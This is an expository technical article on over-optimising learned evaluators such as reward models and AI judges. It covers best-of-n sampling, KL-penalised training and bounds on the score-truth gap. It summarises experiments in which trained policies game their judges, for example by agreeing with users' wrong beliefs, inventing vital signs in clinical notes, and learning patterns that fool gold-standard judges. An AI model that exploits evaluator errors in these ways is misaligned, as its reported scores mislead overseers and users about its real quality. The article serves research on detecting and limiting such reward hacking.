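# Over-optimising a learned evaluator: how staying near its training data bounds the gap between score and true performance

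## A learned score, an optimiser, and the gap between score and truth

A learned evaluator is a function fitted to data that scores a system's outputs to estimate how good they are. Examples include reward models for language models, AI judges, and statistical predictors of business or laboratory outcomes. Engineers use an optimiser to adjust the system so that its outputs score higher. The outputs usually improve up to a point, after which the score can keep rising while their true quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. The usual defence is to keep the system close to the data on which people have checked the evaluator. Mathematical bounds relate that closeness to how much damage over-optimisation can still do.

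### Why people train evaluators

Judging true performance is slow or costly. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experts to compare finished pieces of work, and each comparison took over an hour on average. At that rate, scoring 100,000 outputs in a training run would take about fifty working years of expert time. The team also trained a faster, cheaper automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives a physician's review of a drafted clinical note and a lawyer's check of a legal brief as examples of judgments too expensive to buy in bulk.

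Three settings recur in the literature.

- **Reward models.** People compare pairs of a language model's outputs, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. The language model then trains to raise the reward model's score, which, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, put it, substitutes for an unknown ground-truth reward.
- **AI judges with a rubric.** In the framework of Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, a language model checks an output against one criterion at a time, and the score is the total weight of the criteria met, less penalties, divided by the total positive weight. When they trained a small language model on such scores, the judging cost about 12 dollars for 50 training steps.
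- **Predictors trained on records.** Mou, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search*, fitted an evaluator to logs of past advertising bids, since trying out new bidding plans on live campaigns puts advertisers' money at risk. In chemistry and materials design, the subject of Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, a predictor can score millions of candidates in the time that one true evaluation takes.

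*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) separates learned evaluators from programmatic verifiers, such as a set of software tests that a program must pass. Everything below depends on the evaluator being accurate on data like its training data. That property has no clear meaning for tests, which can be incomplete but were not fitted to a sample.

### Score, truth and the gap

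For a given prompt or design task, let $y$ be an output, such as an answer, a bidding plan or a molecule. The true objective $r^*(y)$ is the value people actually want from $y$. The evaluator $\hat r(y)$ is the estimate of that value that an optimiser can feasibly compute. A policy $\pi$ is a probability distribution over outputs, so $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the system produces $y$. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible answer, and training shifts those probabilities.

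Two averages describe any policy, its true performance $J$ and its proxy score $L$:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r^*(y)],\qquad L(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(y)].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}$ means the average over outputs drawn from $\pi$. The gap is the difference between the two for one and the same policy:

$$L(\pi)-J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(y)-r^*(y)].$$

One more distribution completes the set. The reference distribution $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the one on which people know the evaluator's accuracy. For a language model it is usually the model as it stood before optimisation; for Mou and colleagues it is the archive of past bidding. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, from whom most of these symbols come, measure the evaluator's error as

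$$\varepsilon^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat r(y)-r^*(y))^2\big].$$

The test error is an average over $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, while the gap is an average over $\pi$. When the two distributions are the same, a small test error guarantees a small gap. Once an optimiser has moved $\pi$ away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a small test error is not enough to guarantee a small gap.

Suppose a starting model gives three kinds of answer. Ordinary answers make up 70% of its output and are worth 0.5. Good answers make up 29% and are worth 0.8. The remaining 1% look impressive but have a flaw that makes them worth 0. The evaluator scores the ordinary and good answers correctly, but gives the flawed ones a score of 1. Its mean squared error on the starting model's answers is then $0.01\times 1^2=0.01$, and a tester who drew a hundred of them would expect to find one mistake. The starting model's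 gap is also 0.01. But a policy that produced only flawed answers would have a score of 1, a true performance of 0 and a gap of 1, while the evaluator's error on the starting model's answers would still be 0.01.

The direction of the errors matters as well as their size. If flawed answers in the example scored −1 instead of 1, the test error would still be 0.01, but anyone maximising the score would avoid them. Ma and Zhao prove a general version of this result, showing that for any pool of more than four candidates, there are two predictors with identical mean squared error, one that picks the best candidate and one that picks a candidate as bad as possible.

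Razin and colleagues point out that benchmarks usually test a reward model on a fixed collection of outputs, whereas training applies it to whatever the current policy produces, so published accuracy figures may mislead. The 66% figure for the automated grader of Patwardhan and colleagues may also mislead, because the grader tracked the experts less well on the outputs of capable OpenAI models. They connect this with a tendency of models to favour their own answers, so distance from familiar data may not be the cause there. In the design sciences, *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, 2025) names accurate estimation beyond the available data as the main difficulty of the field.

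### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest optimiser involves no training. It draws $n$ outputs independently from the starting model, scores each with $\hat r$, and returns the one with the highest score. Patwardhan and colleagues used it with $n=4$ and GPT-5 as the judge to improve a model's work.

Although nothing inside the model changes, the procedure as a whole is a new policy, and Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, write it down exactly. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that one draw from the starting model scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two outputs tie, then

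$$\pi^{(n)}(y)=F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n.$$

The first term is the chance that all $n$ draws score at or below $y$. Subtracting the chance that they all score below it leaves the chance that $y$ is the top-scoring draw. With $n=1$ this is the starting model, and larger $n$ means more optimisation. The procedure can return $y$ only if at least one of the $n$ draws was $y$, so no output becomes more than $n$ times as likely as before, which limits how far the policy can move. The ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is called coverage and appears in most of the bounds.

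A second measure of movement is the KL divergence, the average log-ratio between the two distributions:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

For best-of-n, earlier papers gave the divergence as $\log n-(n-1)/n$. Beirami and colleagues showed that this is only an upper bound. With two equally likely outputs, for instance, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2\approx 0.69$, but the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. In the three-answer example with $n=8$, the formula gives 1.20 and the true value is 0.96.

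### Training with a KL penalty

The other optimiser changes the model itself. It rewards a high score and charges for movement away from the starting model:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(y)]-\frac1\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual way to implement the penalty. Each token (a word or piece of a word) receives a penalty proportional to the difference between the log-probabilities that the current and the starting model assign to it. The evaluator's score is applied once, at the end of the answer.

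The ideal solution has a closed form, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines. Add a multiplier $\lambda$ for the condition that probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

$$\hat r(y)-\frac1\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0.$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

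$$\pi_\beta(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\beta\hat r(y)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The trained model is the starting distribution reweighted by the exponential of $\beta$ times the score.

$\beta$ sets what Dandapanthula and colleagues call the optimisation pressure. At $\beta=0$ the policy is the starting model. As $\beta$ grows, the policy gives more probability to high-scoring outputs, and in the limit it gives all of it to the highest-scoring outputs that the starting model could produce. An output with probability zero at the start keeps probability zero. Many papers, including Beirami and colleagues' and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), use $\beta$ for the reciprocal quantity, the weight on the divergence penalty, so a *small* $\beta$ means strong optimisation. From here on $\beta$ multiplies the score. *Revisiting scaling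 laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) instead maximises the score subject to a divergence of at most $K$. A larger $K$ corresponds to a larger $\beta$, until the policy reaches the limit described above.

Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score doesn't change which sample it picks, whereas under the KL penalty it has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. Best-of-n also follows its formula exactly, while a real training run only approximates $\pi_\beta$. Theorists generally analyse $\pi_\beta$ itself, a simplification that Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge.

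### Three questions about an optimised policy

People who ask whether an optimised policy is "safe" or "good" may be asking whether the gap is small, whether the policy beats the starting one, or whether it comes close to the best possible. The three-answer example shows how much the answers to these three questions can differ. The last column compares each policy with one that always gives good answers and so has a true performance of 0.8.

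| Policy | Proxy score $L$ | True performance $J$ | Gap $L-J$ | Change in $J$ from the start | Shortfall from 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.592 | 0.582 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.218 |
| Best-of-8 | 0.798 | 0.721 | 0.077 | +0.139 | 0.079 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.829 | 0.680 | 0.149 | +0.098 | 0.120 |
| Best-of-100 | 0.927 | 0.293 | 0.634 | −0.289 | 0.507 |
| KL penalty, $\beta=5$ | 0.712 | 0.655 | 0.057 | +0.073 | 0.145 |
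| KL penalty, $\beta=20$ | 0.930 | 0.278 | 0.652 | −0.304 | 0.522 |

A small gap means only that the score is accurate. The starting model has the smallest gap in the table but is still a mediocre policy. Best-of-16 gives better answers, even though its gap is fifteen times as large.

Whether a policy beats the starting one depends on the gap at both ends of the move. Rearranging the definitions gives

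$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}})=\big[L(\pi)-L(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]-\big[\text{gap}(\pi)-\text{gap}(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

True performance improves exactly when the score rises by more than the gap does. For best-of-8, the score rises by 0.206 and the gap by 0.067, so true performance improves by 0.139. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this comparison. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy ends up with less true reward than the starting policy had. By this definition, best-of-100 is reward hacking and best-of-16 is not, even though over-optimisation has already begun between best-of-8 and best-of-16, where the score rises and true performance falls.

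Closeness to the best needs a named rival. Huang and colleagues define regret as $J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)$, the true performance that $\pi$ loses against a comparison policy $\pi^*$; the last column of the table is the regret against the policy that always gives good answers. The same rearrangement applies:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\big[L(\pi^*)-L(\pi)\big]+\text{gap}(\pi)-\text{gap}(\pi^*).$$

If the optimiser has found a policy that scores at least as well as $\pi^*$, the first bracket is zero or negative, and the regret is at most the difference between the two gaps. This bound also depends on how accurately the evaluator scores the outputs of $\pi^*$. An evaluator that scores excellent but unusual outputs far too low can cause large regret without making $L(\pi)$ any less believable.

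Published bounds address different questions on this list, sometimes within one paper. Mou and colleagues prove separate theorems about the gap and the regret, and the evaluator's training error counts once in the gap bound and twice in the regret bound. Papers also measure regret against different rivals. Ma and Zhao use the best candidate in the pool that the predictor screened, but the whole pool may be poor. Dandapanthula and colleagues subtract the KL penalty from true performance before they compare policies. Their regret therefore penalises movement away from the starting model in its own right, and a low value does not necessarily mean low regret in $J$ as defined above.

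## How optimising a score leads to its errors

An optimiser can widen the gap between score and true performance through selection or shift, but only shift can make the outputs worse. Selection happens whenever the optimiser chooses outputs by their scores. The highest-scoring output is usually one that the evaluator overrates, though it may still be a good choice. Shift happens when the optimiser makes some outputs much more common than they were in the reference distribution. If the evaluator badly overrates those outputs, true performance can fall while the score keeps rising.

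### The winner is partly lucky

When a decision maker estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option is on average worth less than its estimate, even if none of the estimates is biased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this selection effect its name in decision analysis. In the paper's simplest case, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision maker expects 0.85 on average and gets zero.

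The disappointment shrinks when the options really differ, because the best one then tends to get the highest estimate, but it shrinks slowly. When the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the decision maker picks the right option 73% of the time, yet the disappointment is still 0.54. Smith and Winkler gave that figure in a 2007 correction to the paper, which originally had 0.22.

Best-of-n sampling works the same way. Suppose the true values $r^*$ of a starting model's outputs follow a standard normal distribution, and the evaluator's score is $\hat r=r^*+z$, where the error $z$ is an independent standard normal. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages about 3.24, a figure that *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* shows how to compute. The scores have variance 2, so the winning score averages $3.24\times\sqrt2\approx4.6$. To find what the winner is truly worth,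 take the average true value among outputs with score $s$:

$$\mathbb{E}[r^*\mid\hat r=s]=s\cdot\frac{\text{Var}(r^*)}{\text{Var}(r^*)+\text{Var}(z)}=\frac s2.$$

The winner's true value is therefore about 2.3, and half of its apparent lead over an average output is luck. With 10 draws, the winning score averages 2.2 and the true value 1.1. With 100 draws, they average 3.5 and 1.8. The gap widens as $n$ increases, but more optimisation still helps because true performance also rises, though only half as much as the score.

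Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that moves each estimate towards the value expected before seeing it. In this example, that means halving every score, which corrects the overestimate on average but leaves the order of the outputs unchanged, so the same output is chosen. The remedy can change the choice only if the evaluator is noisier on some outputs than on others, because it then discounts the noisier scores more.

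The steady rise in true value depends on the error being independent of the true value and on how the error is distributed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves the formula for normal errors and, approximately, for small bounded ones. The formula can fail when errors are heavy-tailed.

### Rare errors become common

Dandapanthula and colleagues give a minimal example of shift. A starting model produces a good output 99% of the time and a bad one 1% of the time. Good outputs are worth 0 and score 0. Bad outputs are worth −1, but the evaluator gives them a score of +1. On the starting model's outputs the mean squared error is $0.01\times2^2=0.04$, which looks harmless. By the reweighting formula for training with a KL penalty, the share of bad outputs becomes

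$$p(\beta)=\frac{0.01\,e^{\beta}}{0.99+0.01\,e^{\beta}}.$$

| Optimisation pressure $\beta$ | Share of bad outputs | Proxy score $L$ | True performance $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 7% | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| 4.6 | 50% | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 8 | 97% | 0.97 | −0.97 |

On the outputs of the policy at $\beta=8$, the evaluator's mean squared error is 3.9 instead of 0.04.

Making the bad output rarer helps surprisingly little. If its starting probability is $p$, it makes up half of all outputs when the optimisation pressure $\beta$ reaches $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$. That is 4.6 for $p=0.01$ and 13.8 for $p=10^{-6}$. The evaluator's test error is 10,000 times smaller in the second case, but the bad output reaches the same share with only three times the pressure.

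A short calculation shows when true performance rises and when it falls. Under the KL penalty, the derivative of $\log\pi_\beta(y)$ with respect to $\beta$ is $\hat r(y)-L(\pi_\beta)$, the amount by which an output's score exceeds the current average. Hence

$$\frac{dJ}{d\beta}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\beta}\big[r^*(y)\,(\hat r(y)-L(\pi_\beta))\big]=\text{Cov}_{\pi_\beta}(\hat r,r^*).$$

True performance improves as long as the covariance between score and true performance is positive on the *current* policy's outputs. With independent normal errors, the covariance stays at 1 for every $\beta$, so true performance keeps rising. In the example with one kind of bad output, the covariance is negative from the start. In the earlier example with ordinary, good and flawed answers, it starts positive because the evaluator correctly scores good answers above ordinary ones. It turns negative near $\beta=6.5$,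 where true performance peaks at 0.66, because the remaining choice is by then mostly between good answers and flawed ones. The definition in *Correlated Proxies* requires a proxy to correlate with true performance on the starting policy, which guarantees only that the first small step helps.

Dandapanthula and colleagues reproduced the effect with real models. They had a language model answer trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong belief, allowing it to choose only between the correct answer and the user's. A judge instructed to reward agreement scored the answers. The model initially gave wrong answers 3.1% of the time, and reweighting it towards the judge's scores at $\beta=4$ raised this to 37.7%.

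Their second experiment shows how such errors can survive a check. A small model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of medical visits, and a judge scored the notes for completeness. The judge overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had mentioned. Before training, the researchers had another model revise the judge's rubric in the light of eight ordinary notes with reference scores. Only 1.6% of ordinary notes contained three or more invented vital signs, so a sample of eight had about a 12% chance of including even one. After training against the revised judge, the figure was 19.8%, and quality according to the reference model had dropped from 0.651 to 0.563. (Choosing the eight notes differently, by what the authors call envelope sampling, prevented most of the harm.)

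### The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured

The standard account of over-optimisation comes from a 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI. Human judgments at every stage of optimisation would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. Its scores were treated as the true value of every answer, and it labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

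The gold score first rose and then fell. Two simple curves fitted it well, one for best-of-n sampling and one for reinforcement learning (RL). With $d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$ and the starting model's gold score set to zero, the curves are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ measures the early gain and $b$ how strongly the curve bends down. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that best-of-n peaks at $d=a/2b$ and RL at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. Best-of-n has lost its whole gain at twice its peak distance, and RL at $e\approx2.7$ times its peak distance. Gao and colleagues note that the RL formula cannot be right very close to the start, because its slope there is infinite. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$ (a divergence of about 6),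 and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$ (about 10).

Larger proxy models made over-optimisation milder. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For RL, a single value of $a$ fit every size, and $b$ fell as the proxies grew, which makes the gold score peak higher and at a greater divergence. More training comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, even the large reward models did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one, having started with a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

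"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports two results that complicate using KL divergence to measure the risk of over-optimisation. RL moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so the same divergence can reflect much less optimisation under RL than under best-of-n. Adding a KL penalty to RL raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score. The penalty had the same effect as stopping early, though the paper warns that this finding may depend on its training settings.

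Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to shift, because if selection on independent normal errors were the only problem, the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy score. For example, a reward model may learn from its training data that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. The team inferred the role of shift from the shape of the curves and did not measure the two kinds of error separately. Errors that are not normally distributed might also bend the curve. The design also leaves out any difference between the gold model's scores and what people want.

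### The same pattern with current judges

Those experiments used GPT-3-era models with reward models that output a single number. Researchers have since found the same rise and fall with AI judges that apply written rubrics. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on medical and scientific questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the model's answers to a separate set of questions. They did not train on the stronger judge because it cost 20 times as much per token.

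On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. The gap between the two widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell further, dropping 21.5 points from its peak near step 200 to about 46% at step 600. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in a judge would only shift its curve up or down, so it could not make one curve fall while the other rises. The questions also stayed the same throughout, so the decline must come from changes in the model's answers or in how the stronger judge responded to them. Scoring each answer on a random part of the rubric, redrawn at every step, reduced the fall on science to as little as 16.4 points.

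Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examined individual mistakes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B against either a weak judge, again GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. At each checkpoint, they measured the share of rubric criteria newly credited by the training judge that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science under the weak judge, while it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend under the strong judge.

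The mix of mistakes hardly changed during training. About a third of the false credits went to answers that met only part of a criterion, another third to claims that the answer never made, and the rest to answers that were on the right topic but missed the precise point. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges, even though the weak one made about seven times as many such mistakes. The model produced more of the answers that its judge had been overrating all along, much as in the example with one kind of bad output, and did not need to discover new tricks.

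A more accurate evaluator can help, as the strong judge in that experiment did. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with its own rubrics, the model trained against the strong judge was still improving at the last checkpoint, whereas the model trained against the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. But accuracy on a fixed test set can mislead, as Razin and colleagues warned. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges of creative writing on labels from a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on held-out stories than judges that answered directly, but in seven of eight matched comparisons the reasoning judges produced policies with a lower peak rating from the gold judge.

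In one run with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. Before its specialised training, the same judge was right on only 60% of the test pairs, compared with 83% afterwards, yet it had brought a policy to 542 by the same step. The comparison between reasoning judges and judges that answer directly is uncertain, because the gold judge also answers directly and may share the direct judges' preferences. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the direct judges' policies in 42, which is too close to half to settle the question. Larger judges mostly did better. Loosening the penalty for leaving the starting model also helped, and a fifty-fold reduction raised the peak gold rating from under 400 to over 1,100. Over that range, the policies gained more than they lost by moving away from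 the starting model.

All of these gold standards are models, and other models can fool them. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, learned adversarial patterns that worked on GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B after enough training. If a policy fools the training judge and the gold judge in the same way, the gold curve will understate the decline. The rubric can also hide part of it. Mahmoud and colleagues had their three reference models compare medical answers from before and after training against the strong judge. The models preferred the trained policy on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78% when they did not. The trained answers were more complete, but also less accurate and much less concise, and the rubric gave those faults little weight.

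### Why a small training error guarantees so little

Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025), in a summary of their paper *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, ask when low error on the training data guarantees low regret. They call a data distribution $D$ safe, for an error tolerance $\eta$ and a regret limit $\ell$, if every evaluator whose average error on $D$ is at most $\eta$ leads to a policy with regret below $\ell$. The policy is whichever maximises the evaluator's score, with or without a penalty. They measure errors as a fraction of the range of the true reward, and regret on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

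Any distribution $D$ that gives every output some probability is safe if $\eta$ is small enough. The proof is short for a system that gives a single answer to a single prompt. Suppose the evaluator scores an answer at least as high as the best one, although that answer is truly worse by $\ell$ or more. The evaluator's errors on the two answers must add up to at least $\ell$. Each answer has probability at least $\min_y D(y)$, so the average error is at least $\ell\cdot\min_y D(y)$. An evaluator with a smaller average error therefore can't score such an answer as high as the best one.

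For tasks with many steps, Fluri and colleagues' condition is

$$\eta<\frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\text{range}(J)}{\text{range}(r^*)}\cdot\min_yD(y)\cdot\ell,$$

where $y$ stands for a pair of a situation and an action, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the factor by which a reward loses value with each step of delay. They show that no better condition is possible beyond a factor of $\sqrt2$.

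The requirement is hard to meet because it depends on the minimum probability over all outputs. In the example with a 1% bad output, the single-answer version allows an average error of at most 0.01, but the evaluator's is 0.02. For free text, the allowed error is much smaller. An answer of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, and the rarest answers are far less likely than that. No amount of testing could establish so small an error.

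The negative results assume a fixed error tolerance $\eta$. If some policy has regret of at least $\ell$, and its possible outputs have a combined probability below $\eta$ under $D$, then $D$ is unsafe, because an evaluator can give those outputs the highest scores and be right everywhere else without exceeding the tolerance. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot whose reward model has been trained to penalise harmful answers. A harmful answer can come in any language or in odd styles, such as one with a cat emoji in place of every space, and some of these will hardly appear in the training data. If there are at least $1/\eta$ bad policies with no outputs in common, no data distribution is safe, because the data cannot cover them all well; a hundred such styles are enough when the tolerance is 1%.

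Part of the claim holds under regularisation, meaning a penalty for leaving the reference policy. If the error is small enough and the reference policy is not already the best choice once the penalty is counted, the trained policy is certain to beat the reference policy. For a fixed error tolerance, however, the negative result still holds. Fluri and colleagues prove this for a broad class of penalties, and separately for the usual method of training on human comparisons with a KL penalty. That method is unsafe whenever every prompt has some bad answer that the reference policy gives rarely enough.

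The KL penalty doesn't stop the policy from exploiting large errors on rare answers. Suppose $\beta=1$ and the evaluator scores every answer 0 except one bad answer, whose true value is −1. If the starting model gives that answer once in a million times, it needs a score of about 13.8 to make up half the trained policy's output. This mistake adds only 0.000015 to the evaluator's average error on the starting model's answers. For an answer a thousand times rarer, the necessary score is 20.7, and the contribution to the average error is roughly 700 times smaller. The score needed to overcome the penalty grows with the logarithm of the answer's rarity, while the mistake's weight in the average error shrinks in proportion to the answer's frequency.

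These theorems describe the worst evaluator consistent with the test error. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning usually does better than the worst case, and they leave open how many failures in practice have this cause. Gao and colleagues' gradual curves suggest that real reward models are much better than the worst case, though not good enough to prevent true performance from falling.

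The argument about the KL penalty also needs an evaluator that can give very large scores. A judge that scores from 0 to 1 can't give a score of 13.8. At $\beta=1$, training against such a judge makes an answer at most $e\approx2.7$ times as likely as before, so a one-in-a-million answer stays rare. At $\beta=20$ the limit is a factor of 485 million, so the cap on the score no longer prevents that answer from becoming common.

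## The basic bound: error on known data plus a cost for moving away

Fluri and colleagues prove that an unconstrained optimiser can score well but perform badly, even when the evaluator's average error is tiny. If the optimiser stays close to the reference distribution, the same average error does limit the gap between score and true performance. The gap is at most the evaluator's error on known data plus a term that grows with the distance moved from that distribution. Published bounds differ mainly in how they measure that distance.

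### Splitting the gap in two

Let $f(y)=|\hat r(y)-r^*(y)|$ be the size of the evaluator's error on output $y$. An average never exceeds the average of the absolute values, so

$$L(\pi)-J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(y)-r^*(y)]\le\mathbb{E}_\pi[f].$$

This step loses nothing if the evaluator overrates every output it gets wrong. It loses something when overrated and underrated outputs would have cancelled out. Now add and subtract the average error on the reference distribution:

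$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[f]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f]}_{\text{error on known data}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\pi[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f]}_{\text{cost of moving}}.$$

People can estimate the first term by checking a sample of reference outputs. The second term equals $\sum_y(\pi(y)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))f(y)$, which is large only if the policy has added probability where the evaluator is badly wrong. Nobody knows $f(y)$ for every output, so a usable bound has to replace it with a cruder quantity.

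### Four ways to bound the cost of moving

The crudest replacement is the largest error, $f_{\max}$. The total variation distance $D_{\text{TV}}=\frac12\sum_y|\pi(y)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)|$ is the amount of probability that the optimiser has taken from some outputs and given to others. The added probability raises the average error by at most $f_{\max}D_{\text{TV}}$, and the removed probability can only lower it, so

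$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[f]\le\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f]+f_{\max}D_{\text{TV}}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This form assumes that errors have a maximum and nothing about where they occur.

The second form uses coverage. Multiplying and dividing by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[f]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}f(y)\right]\le C_{\max}(\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f],\qquad C_{\max}(\pi)=\max_y\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

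Errors can now be any size, but every output that $\pi$ can produce must have nonzero probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ then adds at most $C_{\max}-1$ times the error on known data.

The third form replaces the largest ratio with an average. Write $w=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which averages 1 on the reference distribution. Because $w-1$ averages zero there, subtracting a constant from $f$ changes nothing:

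$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(w-1)(f-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f])\big]\le\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}\;\text{sd}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(f).$$

The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. Here $\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[(w-1)^2]$ is the chi-squared divergence and $\text{sd}(f)$ is the standard deviation of the error. Both must be finite. (Huang and colleagues put a factor of one half in front of the divergence, so their formulas look slightly different.)

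The quantity $C(\pi)=1+\chi^2$ equals $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}]$, the coverage ratio averaged over the policy's own outputs. It can be far smaller than the largest ratio. If an output has probability one in a million under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and one in a thousand under $\pi$, and the two policies otherwise barely differ, the largest ratio is 1,000 but the average is about 2.

The fourth form needs a distance between outputs, such as the difference between two designs' measurements. Suppose that $f$ changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance. Picture carrying the reference distribution's probability, piece by piece, to where the policy has it. A piece carried a distance $d$ changes its contribution to the average error by at most $Kd$ times its size. Adding up the pieces under the cheapest plan gives

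$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[f]\le\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f]+K\,W_1(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance. The constant $K$ is at most the sum of the Lipschitz constants of $\hat r$ and $r^*$, so the true objective has to be smooth as well as the evaluator. In exchange, the two distributions need not overlap at all.

### The bounds on a small example, and why KL is loose

In the example with one kind of bad output, the share of bad outputs has risen from 1% to 50%. The error is 2 on bad outputs and 0 on good ones, so the average error has risen from 0.02 to 1.0, and the gap is now also 1.0.

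| Measure of distance | Its value | Calculation | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.49 | $0.02+2\times0.49$ | 1.00 |
| Largest coverage ratio | 50 | $50\times0.02$ | 1.00 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 24.3 | $0.02+0.199\times4.92$ | 1.00 |
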